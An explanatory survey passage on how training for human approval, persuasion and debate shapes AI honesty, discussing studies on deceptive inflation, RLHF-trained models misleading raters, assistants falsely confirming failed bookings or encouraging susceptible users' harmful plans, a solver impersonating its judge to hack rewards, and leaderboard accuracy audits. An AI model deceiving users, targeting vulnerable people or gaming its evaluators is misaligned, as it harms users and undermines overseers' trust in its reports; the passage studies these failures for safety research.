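The trained model must have won mostly with pitches that GPT-4o considered honest, because at the measured rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 pitches would have misrepresented the product. The extra misrepresentation therefore looks more like a side effect of the training than the reason for the model's success.

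The experiment also provides little evidence about rivalry between suppliers, although El and Zou describe it as a study of market competition. The same model produced both versions that competed for the characters' approval during training, as in ordinary preference training, which needs no competitor. El and Zou compared the trained models with the untrained ones and the two training methods with each other, but they report no model trained without rivalry. They also report none trained on randomly picked pitches, which would have shown whether some of the harm comes from this kind of training regardless of what the audience likes.

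### When raters see only part of the work

El and Zou's simulated customers saw the sales pitches but not the product description behind them, so they couldn't penalize made-up details. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) call this problem partial observability in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Raters see only part of what the model did, or only some of the facts they need to judge it. The problem is likely to become more common as assistants do more work on websites and in software that the user never looks at.

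In their main example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose an untouched computer is worth 0 to the user and a failed installation is worth −5. A rater who sees the error message gives −5. A rater who sees no message, and thinks it 80% likely that the assistant left the computer alone, gives −1 on average. Hiding the message raises the score by four points, even though the installation still failed.

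Lang and colleagues generalise this by splitting the value that raters perceive into three parts. Averaged over everything a model does,

perceived value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Training selects for the behaviour that raters value most. If that behaviour is actually worse than the best available one, but raters value it at least as highly, they must overestimate it more or underestimate it less than they do the best one. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, as when a model hides the error message. They call the second overjustification, where a model sacrifices some real value to make its work look good, for instance by filling a log with needless detail to reassure the user.

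A rater who knew exactly how the model behaves and reasoned perfectly could give correct scores on average without seeing anything. Real raters don't have that knowledge. Lang and colleagues also show that a developer who knows what raters assume about the hidden part can sometimes work out the true values from their choices. In other cases, several different sets of values fit the same choices, and the developer can't tell which set is right, however much feedback they collect.

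In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether preference training makes models better at fooling people. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. Raters could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, they had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. They earned more for correct judgements.

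The researchers trained the reading model in two ways. One used a preference model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other used one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because raters in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. Training raised the share of answers that raters approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely changed the share that was correct. Raters also approved more of the wrong answers:

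| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's abstract are the percentage-point differences in the first and last rows. The trained reading model invented more convincing quotations and statistics and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests that raters were likely to try. One such program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but programs like it usually failed a rater's first test.

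In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report what they consider major bugs in the original study's code. The preference models scored the reading model's arguments without seeing the passage, so they could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones. The training software also cut the passages so short that, in about 88% of cases, the reading model couldn't have worked out the right answer and could raise its score only by arguing more persuasively.

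Chandna and colleagues corrected the version of the reading experiment that used Chatbot Arena votes, and found no support for the original claim. They gave the full passage to both the preference model and the model in training, switched to a newer model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose to about 70% during training, compared with 50% for guessing. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed close to guessing, which suggests that access to the full passage accounted for most of the improvement.

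This correction covers one of the three experiments. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the test with human raters, so they don't know how often people would approve the corrected model's remaining errors. They also didn't retrain the model from the programming experiment, where the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the preference model because real raters don't have time to check every answer against a long article. They added that common training software cuts texts short, and that they had neither instructed the model to deceive nor explicitly rewarded deception. The first point is a fair defence of the preference model, since real raters often lack the relevant facts. But it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model being trained, because raters' limited time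 doesn't affect how much text that model can process.

The reading experiment is therefore best understood as an extreme case because, in the terms of the earlier worked example, the check rate was close to zero and the model mostly couldn't find the correct answer. It is weak evidence about ordinary preference training, in which the model can often earn approval by being right. Despite the criticism, the experiment still shows that arguments the model learned from a preference model that couldn't see the passage also persuaded people who could. Wen and colleagues' own comparison supports this finding. When they rewarded models only for correct answers, the models' remaining errors misled raters far less often.

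### How models single out susceptible users

Carroll, one of the critics, had found stronger reasons for concern about user feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other models. They repeated the cycle of conversations, ratings and training until the ratings stopped improving.

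In one simulation, users asked the assistant to book a trip. The booking software always failed, but users couldn't see this and disliked hearing about the error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk users out of the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. This is a conversational example of what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. Users would eventually discover the missing booking, so ratings collected later might have discouraged the lie.

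In another setting, users discussed temptations such as drug use with an assistant that acted as a therapist. When users rewarded encouragement, the assistant learned to provide it. Williams and colleagues then had most users reward sensible advice and only a small minority reward encouragement. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the assistant learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

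A majority of users who reward good advice does not protect a minority who reward bad advice, because the formula for preference training adjusts the probabilities of answers separately for each prompt. The prompt includes whatever the model knows about the user, so the model can give good advice to one user and bad advice to another. It gets the highest total score by giving each user what that user rewards. The size of the minority matters only because training must include enough of these users for the model to learn to tell them apart.

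Williams and colleagues point out that hired raters offer less opportunity for this. The model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tactics that work on raters in general. A user reveals much more during a conversation. This reason to distrust users' votes differs from Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that users share the misconception they are asking about. Tactics tailored to a user could also affect people who know the facts but are lonely or want permission to do something harmful.

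Such targeting is hard to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the trained models often scored about the same as before training, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the scores didn't change at all. These tests contain few of the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues also tried mixing ordinary safety training into each cycle. In the therapy setting, this improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data.

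Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but it sometimes replaced one harmful behaviour with another. In the booking task, the filter stopped the assistant from claiming success, but the assistant learned to discourage users from booking instead, which was harder for the filter to detect.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers created the susceptible users themselves. The experiments show that models can learn through training to find and exploit such users where they exist, but not how many real users would give a thumbs-up to advice that harms them. The models still targeted these users when the descriptions didn't call them gullible. Similar harmful behaviour emerged in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

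### Why persuasive models make more errors

In three experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked 76,977 UK adults for their views on political issues before and after they talked to an AI model, which in most cases had instructions to change their minds. The researchers used AI to extract 466,769 checkable claims from about 91,000 conversations and rate their accuracy. Professional fact-checkers also rated a sample of the claims, and their ratings closely matched the AI's.

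These experiments selected for persuasiveness rather than approval. The two can differ, because people can enjoy a conversation without changing their minds, or change their minds after one they disliked. But the method was similar to using a preference model. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the user's opinion. In new conversations, the assistant generated at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive.

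With Llama models, this selection moved people's opinions a further 2.32 points on a 100-point scale, lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, and added about one claim per conversation. Training the same models to imitate roughly 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points but did not make the models significantly more persuasive. Of the two methods, only the one that succeeded in increasing persuasion reduced accuracy.

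The number of claims appears to explain much of this pattern. The researchers randomly assigned eight persuasion strategies, and giving facts and evidence was the most effective. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. With this strategy, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other strategies, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with an opinion shift of about 0.3 points.

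A model that makes more claims can be both more persuasive and less accurate. Somebody in a nine-minute conversation can't check 25 claims, so a false one may persuade about as well as a true one. But a model probably has reliable information about only a limited number of relevant facts. If it makes five claims, it can use its five most reliable, whereas the twentieth is more likely to be poorly recalled or guessed. Rewarding persuasion encourages the model to keep adding claims after it has run out of reliable ones.

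In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and strategy, conversations contained 22.1 claims on average, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. Conversations in the most persuasive combinations therefore contained roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims instead of 0.9, and 15.5 accurate claims instead of 4.7. People had no easy way to tell the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones.

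This explanation implies that the falsehoods themselves add nothing to a model's persuasiveness, and two findings support it. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information. It made more inaccurate claims than under the ordinary instruction to use facts, but it was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims also weren't associated with greater persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The first test is fairly weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, too little to show how persuasive a model could be if it lied much more.

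The role of the number of claims is also less certain than the effect of the strategies, because the researchers assigned strategies at random but did not vary the number of claims on its own. Telling a model to use evidence may also make it sound more confident or better organised, which could explain part of that instruction's success.

If errors are only a by-product, a company could in principle penalise false claims and keep much of the persuasive effect. It would need to check claims during training, and the model might run out of well-supported claims to make. Without that check, a false claim earns the same reward as an equally convincing true one.

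The experiments also compared two versions of GPT-4o that were probably about the same size but that OpenAI had trained differently. The March 2025 version moved opinions 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't see how the training differed, so the comparison can't show whether users' approval had anything to do with these results.

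## Whether the true side wins a debate

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, nobody contradicted the assistant, so a false claim could persuade people about as well as a true one. A debate adds an opponent who gains by exposing the false claim. Researchers have studied such debates since 2018, mainly as a way for people to supervise AI systems that have more knowledge than their supervisors. The true side tends to win if the debaters argue for opposite verdicts, the judge can check their evidence and the question has a settled answer. When one of these conditions isn't met, the true side's advantage usually shrinks and sometimes disappears.

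*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training models through debate. Two models answer the same question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the model that gave the most useful true information. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is right, models trained to win will learn to give honest answers, and users can later get those answers without reading the debates.

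The judge can be far less capable than the debaters because each objection narrows the dispute. In an example adapted from Irving and colleagues, Alice claims there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, when there are really 78,498. The judge can't count them all, but Alice also has to say how many lie in each half of the range. If her two numbers add up to 78,500, at least one is false, and her opponent, Bob, points out a false one. She then has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds the dispute has shrunk to a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues show that with perfect play, a judge with little computing power could settle a very broad class of problems this way, probably far broader than it could settle by checking one model's answer.

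For the true side to win a debate, the judge needs some evidence that neither side can fake. Irving and colleagues point out that two models can't usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin. In their small experiment, debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that saw nothing else. The debaters could pick misleading pixels but couldn't alter them. The classifier was right 88.9% of the time with six pixels the debaters picked, compared with 59.4% with six random pixels.

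### A hidden story and verified quotations

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate between language models that argued in ordinary prose. For each question about a science-fiction story of roughly 7,000 tokens, they kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds. The judge, a person or another model, never saw the story, but the debaters could quote from it, and software marked every quotation that matched the text.

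For comparison, other judges talked to a single adviser, a setup that researchers call consultancy. The adviser had also read the story and could use the same quotation tool. It argued for the correct answer in half of the sessions and for the wrong one in the other half, and the judge didn't know which. These are the shares of questions that judges answered correctly:

| What the judge had | Model judges | Human judges |
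|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | 89% or more (estimated) |

People who judged debates did nearly as well as people who had read the story. Their confidence also helped predict whether they were right. They were at least 75% sure of their verdict on about two thirds of the questions, and on those they were right 94% of the time.

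The gap between debate and a single adviser is harder to interpret for the model judges. Julian Michael, who had run an earlier debate experiment, said in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the model judge had accepted the single adviser's answer about 90% of the time. Even if such a judge accepts every right answer, it also accepts 80% of the wrong ones, so it can be right at most 60% of the time. Much of debate's 22-point lead may therefore come from the judge's tendency to accept whatever a single adviser argues. The gap was 10 points for human judges, who were harder to fool.

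Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive. A model wrote up to 16 versions of an argument, and another model that hadn't read the story kept the one most likely to convince the judge. This method selects for approval regardless of accuracy. Even so, judges of debates became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, while judges who heard a single adviser became less accurate.

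These opposite results make sense because a general gain in persuasiveness cancels out when a model debates a copy of itself. On the Elo scale that Khan and colleagues used, a side with a 200-point lead wins 76% of the time, whether the ratings are 200 and 0 or 500 and 300. The judge's accuracy rises only if the extra effort helps the correct side more than the wrong side. It did in these debates, presumably because a longer search turns up better quotations and the story contains more of them for the correct answer. A single adviser has no opponent improving at the same rate, so the judge believes wrong advisers more often. If the judge believed every adviser, accuracy would fall to 50%.

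The true side can also lose because it is argued badly. Khan and colleagues read the debates that people had judged wrongly and found that the most common problem was a weak argument for the correct answer, usually with badly chosen quotations. Earlier experiments on the same question set fit this explanation. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people write the arguments for debates of one or two turns, but these debates did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judges and let them question the debaters between turns. These judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4.

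Khan and colleagues also warn that their results depend on the quotation tool. Without it, a model defending the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to find out. Milgrom and Roberts's theory of competing persuaders similarly assumes that nobody can forge evidence. In the experiment, the debaters' only advantage over the judge was access to the text. A debater that also reasons better than its judge could cause problems that quotations don't solve.

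### The same persuasion without an opponent

The single advisers misled many judges even though the software checked their quotations too. Similarly, the chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' simulation could mislead users using only true facts.

A series of experiments on conspiracy theories shows how far this can go outside a reading test. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each participant then discussed it with a model that had instructions to argue either for the theory or against it. Fact-checking software rated about nine in ten of the theories false. Participants gave their belief in the theory on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and it changed by these amounts on average:

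| Model | After arguments for the theory | After arguments against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Except in the third row, the models were allowed to lie, and truth had no consistent advantage on average. But it did have an advantage among the largest changes. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

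Approval did not favour the truth either. In the first experiment, people rated the arguments for the theories 4.11 out of 5 on average, and the arguments against them 3.84. They also found the model that promoted the theories more informative and more collaborative. The second experiment gave similar results. One likely reason is that participants had chosen theories they half believed, so the model that promoted a theory was agreeing with them. Costello and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether the preference held across all four experiments.

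Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced the share of false claims in its case for the theories from 22.8% to 5.9% and cut its effect on belief by roughly two thirds. The effect fell partly because the model never made its assigned case in 15% of conversations. In many of these, it began listing facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In the remaining conversations, it kept 64% of its earlier effect, mostly by choosing true facts that sounded suspicious and leaving out their context. Checking every claim would have turned up few errors, but an opponent could have supplied the missing context.

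Costello and colleagues came close to testing such an opponent. For ethical reasons, everyone who had heard the case for a theory then talked to a second copy of the model, which rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But the researchers also told participants that the first model had misled them, which a rival company could only allege, so the test was not a fair contest.

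GPT-5.2 was the exception among the newer models. When the researchers told it to promote a theory, it usually argued against the theory, and belief in it fell by 14 points. The company that trains a model can therefore give truth an advantage even when no opponent argues for it, but this depends on the company wanting to.

People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. Arguments against the theories reduced the share who would post in support by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments in favor raised it by at most 8.8 points, even with models that changed private beliefs about equally in both directions. Costello and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to share claims that may turn out to be false because doing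 so could damage their reputation.

### When the judge can see the whole problem

In Khan and colleagues' debates, the judge lacked information that the debaters had, so even a mediocre debater could help by quoting the right passage. On a mathematics or coding problem, the judge can see everything and may still miss the error. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and others tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic, as well as on questions about text hidden from the judge. When no text was hidden, judges were not consistently more accurate after a debate than when they answered alone, and debate's advantage over a single adviser was smaller than in the reading test.

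Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the reason. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2. One model proposed a solution, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Neither debater had to defend a view it had not chosen. The single adviser used for comparison could also defend its own solution, so it was not handicapped by having to argue for answers it would have rejected.

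Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of strong and weak models and had no effect in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. In the three pairings that improved, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before.

In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, so it had little to contribute. The judge also checked less. With the gpt-oss models, the judge had done its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts when it heard only the proposer, but in 31% when it also heard the critic, because it mostly summarised what the two sides had said. A second opinion can therefore reduce checking if the judge treats it as a substitute. The experiment can't show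 which problem mattered more, because there were only five pairings and the two problems always occurred together.

On the programming problems, adding a second independent adviser did not help judges as much as debate did, because the second adviser argued for an answer without scrutinising the first adviser's argument. Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Later rebuttals changed almost no verdicts, so these judges did not need the long chain of objections that Irving and colleagues had imagined.

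The evidence from human judges is more tentative. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, such as whether the United States had to regulate an existing market for supersonic flight in the 1970s. About half of the human judges began with a mistaken general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. The share of judges who were right rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser instead of a debate, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

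Going by the percentages, only about 92 people judged these debates, so 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. The two groups also started ten points apart. If some of the debate group's wrong first answers were unlucky guesses, its score would tend to rise on a second attempt even without useful advice. The result suggests that people can learn something from opposing arguments when there is no hidden text to quote, but probably much less than Khan and colleagues' judges learned from verified quotations.

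The debates did not consistently make model judges more accurate. Without an implanted belief, GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90% accuracy after the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. Both models already knew far more about the subject than the human judges did, so they had less to learn from the debates.

### Training models to win debates

Most of these experiments used models that had not been trained to debate. The original proposal was to train models through debate, which could teach them to make honest arguments but could also teach them the judge's weaknesses.

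In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) again used questions about stories hidden from the judge. To avoid the gullibility that Michael had criticised, they first trained a calibrated judge, whose stated confidence matched how often it was right. They then trained a Llama model to win debates against copies of itself, using a variant of Rafailov and colleagues' method. The judge became more accurate as the debaters became stronger. No version of the single-adviser setup produced a similar significant gain. Khan and colleagues' finding therefore does not depend only on their gullible judge.

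*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) reported a similar result using a different form of optimisation. Tournaments evolved written debating instructions over 15 generations, keeping those that won. The judge's accuracy on new questions rose along with the debaters' win rates, although selection did not depend on knowing the correct answers.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, asked whether the trained model itself gives more correct answers. One of Google's Gemini models solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker one judged the solutions. In the comparison condition, the solver earned its reward just by convincing the judge. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy eventually fell. It had learned to insert comments impersonating the judge into its solutions. These comments appeared in about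 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%.

In the debate condition, the same model also learned to play a critic, which received more reward the less the judge believed the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained with an answer key. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak for the rest of the training, which matters more than the higher peak. A company without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so it wouldn't know when to stop training a model that has no critic.

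Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions side by side and rewarding the one it preferred, as in preference training. Accuracy peaked lower than with a single solution, and the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. The critic's only task is to look for the solver's mistakes and explain them to the judge, which neither solver has to do in a side-by-side comparison.

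The critic, however, learned to attack solutions whether or not they were correct, even when instructed to confirm the correct ones. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers had to limit its critiques to 150 words or fewer. When they deliberately weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the weaker judge, but those replies were full of bold type, capital letters and accusations.

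The solver's accuracy nevertheless improved about as much when the researchers told the critic to mislead the judge. For training to work, correct solutions must survive the critic's attacks more often than wrong ones do, which can happen even when many of the attacks are bluffs. This suits a developer who wants only the solver's answers, but users following a dispute between two rival assistants would also have to read the bluffs.

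### Majorities and shared opinions

Some researchers use "debate" for a different arrangement, in which several models discuss a question and then vote, without a judge. The models do not have opposed interests and can give in to each other. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) describes two such failures. In one, a model abandons a correct answer to agree with the others. In the other, a model assessing the discussion repeats whichever answer sounds most polished or confident, even if it contains serious errors.

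Discussion alone does not favour the truth. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which each participant may change its answer after hearing the others. If their criticism contains no useful information, a participant's average chance of being right stays the same from round to round, and any gain comes from taking a majority vote. If three models are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority answer is right 78% of the time. But discussion makes their answers more alike, and if they all end up giving the same answer, the majority is right only 70% of the time. Useful criticism raises the participants' accuracy, but by less with each round, so the growing similarity of their answers can make a long discussion end up worse than a short one.

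Carro and colleagues found this kind of conformity among model judges, who discussed their verdicts in panels after each debate. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges who were right gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong switched to the correct answer only 8.6% of the time. When the panels contained different models with different assigned personalities, minority judges who were right gave up their answer 11.1% of the time, and those who were wrong switched to the correct one 27.8% of the time. In panels of three copies of a single model, minority judges who were right had been more confident than those who were wrong, so a lack of confidence doesn't explain why they gave in.

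Asking rival assistants the same question may therefore help less than it seems if the assistants make the same mistakes. Discussion didn't improve accuracy on Carro and colleagues' human panels either. About 63% of panelists were right after the debate, and 62% after discussing it. Taking a vote without discussion worked at least as well.

It is unclear what winning a debate means when the question has no settled answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, used 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They first asked four models directly which side they took. Then they described to each model a judge who held the opposite view and let it choose which side to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but rarely switched when they knew nothing about the judge.

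Expecting an opponent did not reliably prevent this. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched less often when they expected an opponent than when they expected none, but the two OpenAI models switched more often. A company whose assistant knows what its user thinks has a similar choice, and these results give little reason to expect that a rival would make the assistant defend a view the user would not welcome.

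The real judge in these debates was another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to be objective. Debaters won more often when they defended the view they had originally expressed, which Carro and colleagues take as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge chose the same side in about 85% of the repeated debates on a question, largely regardless of which debater argued for it. The judge may have favored the debaters' own views because it already shared them, which is likely among models that learned from similar text. When a different model compared individual arguments without knowing what the debaters believed, it rated their arguments for views they didn't hold as clearer and more relevant.

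## What chatbot leaderboards reward

On a chatbot leaderboard, two AI answers compete as in a debate, but neither model is given the other's answer to criticise, so only the voter can catch an error. Arena, which began at UC Berkeley in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena, fits the Bradley-Terry formula to users' votes between pairs of unnamed models, so a model's rating depends on the strength of its opponents as well as on how often it won.

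The top models' ratings are close together. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models for everyday text chat, using 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 more than the second model and 26 more than the tenth. A 26-point lead means winning about 54% of comparisons, so anything that makes voters like a model's answers slightly more can move it up several places. Companies care about their models' places, and Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people now use these scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment.

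### An audit of two million claims

In July 2026 Arena published an audit of more than 2 million factual claims. They came from about 130,000 comparisons in text chat and 40,000 in Search Arena, a separate leaderboard for models that can search the web. The audit rated 87% of the claims in text chat as true, and 89% of those in search. It works as follows:

1. From a random sample of comparisons, Arena extracts the claims in each answer and keeps only those that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. A statement of the US president's age qualifies, but a statement that the president is doing a good job doesn't.
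2. Arena corrects its AI agents' estimates of how likely each claim is to be true, using a set of claims that it had already verified, so that the probabilities match how often such claims turn out to be true.
3. For each answer, Arena averages the probabilities of all its claims. The answer with the higher average wins, and a larger gap counts as a clearer win.

If p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> are the two averages, the result for answer A is

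1 / (1 + exp(−(p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>B</sub>) / T))

A result of 1 is a complete win and 0.5 is a tie. Arena chose the constant T so that these results vary as much as the votes do. If T were 0.1, for example, an answer that averages 95% would get a result of 0.73 against one that averages 85%.

Some answers contain nothing to check, such as a poem or a refusal. About 24% of the text comparisons had no checkable claim on either side. Arena handles the possible cases like this:

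| Which answers make checkable claims | Result in the audit |
|---|---|
| Both | The formula decides |
| One, and its claims are true on the whole | Tie |
| One, and its claims are false on the whole | That answer loses |
| Neither | The audit ignores the comparison, but the vote still counts |

Under these rules, a model that never made a checkable claim would tie most of its comparisons and win a few, which would put it a little above the middle of an accuracy ranking. To reach the top, a model has to make claims that are more accurate than its rivals'.

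The last step combines accuracy with votes. Arena looks for the set of ratings that minimises

(1 − w) × (misfit with the votes) + w × (misfit with the accuracy results)

plus a small penalty for extreme ratings. The weight w is 0.25 by default. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), that is enough to keep inaccurate models away from the top, while a weight of 100% would favour an answer with very little information, all of it true, over a helpful one that is 90% true. Arena also warns that the checking is "very pedantic". Users have to switch the accuracy adjustment on, so a company that wants to lead the standard ranking still has to win votes.

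When a score averages accuracy across an answer's claims, one false claim lowers it far more in an answer with two claims than in one with twenty, and an invented publication date counts as much as a wrong dose of medicine. A model can also raise its average by omitting its least certain claims, which readers would often want it to do.

The average is also a poor guide to how many errors a reader meets. Text answers contained five claims on average, so at 87% accuracy they had about two errors for every three answers. Search answers were slightly more accurate but contained nearly ten claims, so they averaged about one error each.

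### Popular models and accurate models

The weak correlation that Arena found between models' popularity and their accuracy is positive, so voters don't systematically prefer the less accurate models. But a model's popularity reveals little about whether its claims are true. Most of the models with the highest vote-based scores lost points as Arena gave accuracy more weight. The companies differed in how their scores responded and in how their accuracy had developed:

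| Company | Score as accuracy gains weight | Accuracy of its models over time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mostly rises | Steady improvement |
| SpaceXAI (Grok) | Rises or stays flat | Fell sharply with Grok 4.1, then recovered |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Falls or stays flat | Roughly level over the past year |
| Google (Gemini) | Falls or stays flat | Roughly level, with the older Gemini 2.5 still the most accurate |
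| Meta (Muse Spark 1.1) | Falls heavily | Large recent improvement from a low level |

Much of the fall among top models would happen even if voters were indifferent to errors, although it looks like a penalty for popularity. When two qualities are only weakly related, a model that is exceptional in one will usually be closer to average in the other. If the correlation between popularity and accuracy were 0.2, for example, a model two standard deviations above the mean in popularity would be expected to be only 0.4 standard deviations above it in accuracy. Giving accuracy more weight would then lower the model's combined score, even though it is still more accurate than the average model.

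Voters liked each new generation of models better at nearly every company, but only OpenAI's models also became steadily more accurate. What the other companies did to please voters mostly didn't make their models more accurate, though OpenAI's record shows that a company can improve on both at once. Companies train their models on much more than votes, so neither trend shows what effect the votes had.

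Accuracy varied a little by subject. Models did best in mathematics, reasonably well in software, medicine and science, and worst on legal and government questions. Few voters could spot an error in a legal answer without looking it up.

### What the correlation leaves open

Arena's correlation is across models rather than individual answers, so it could appear even if no voter ever noticed an error. For example, newer models might both write better and know more, which would make popularity and accuracy rise together. A more direct test would take the comparisons in which one answer was clearly more accurate and count how often that answer won the vote. The audit collected the data for this test, but Arena reported only how the models' overall scores relate.

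The checkers are also AI systems, and they could share misconceptions with the models they check or rely on the same mistaken web page. Arena argues that models are increasingly better than people at checking facts. But in September 2026 it reported that AI judges pick their own answers 70% more often than human voters do. That result is about choosing between whole answers, and verifying a claim against a source depends less on taste, but a similar bias could favour companies whose models resemble the checkers.

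Many misleading answers also contain no false claim that a web search could expose. The audit skips praise for a bad business plan and can't detect facts that an answer leaves out. Arena acknowledges that the audit also can't check an assistant's claim that it ran a program's tests and they all passed.

Arena started to measure that last kind of falsehood in its Alignment Index of October 2026, but it published no second factuality report between July and November of that year. The index compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which an assistant carried out tasks for a user. Among other things, it counts cases where the assistant misrepresented what it had completed. Arena found that newer generations did better, though even leading models sometimes reported checks they had never performed.

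### Length, formatting and tone

Before Arena measured accuracy, the research group LMSYS, which then ran the leaderboard, tried to remove the influence of presentation from the votes. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, August 2024) introduced this method, called style control. Many people wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and Claude so low.

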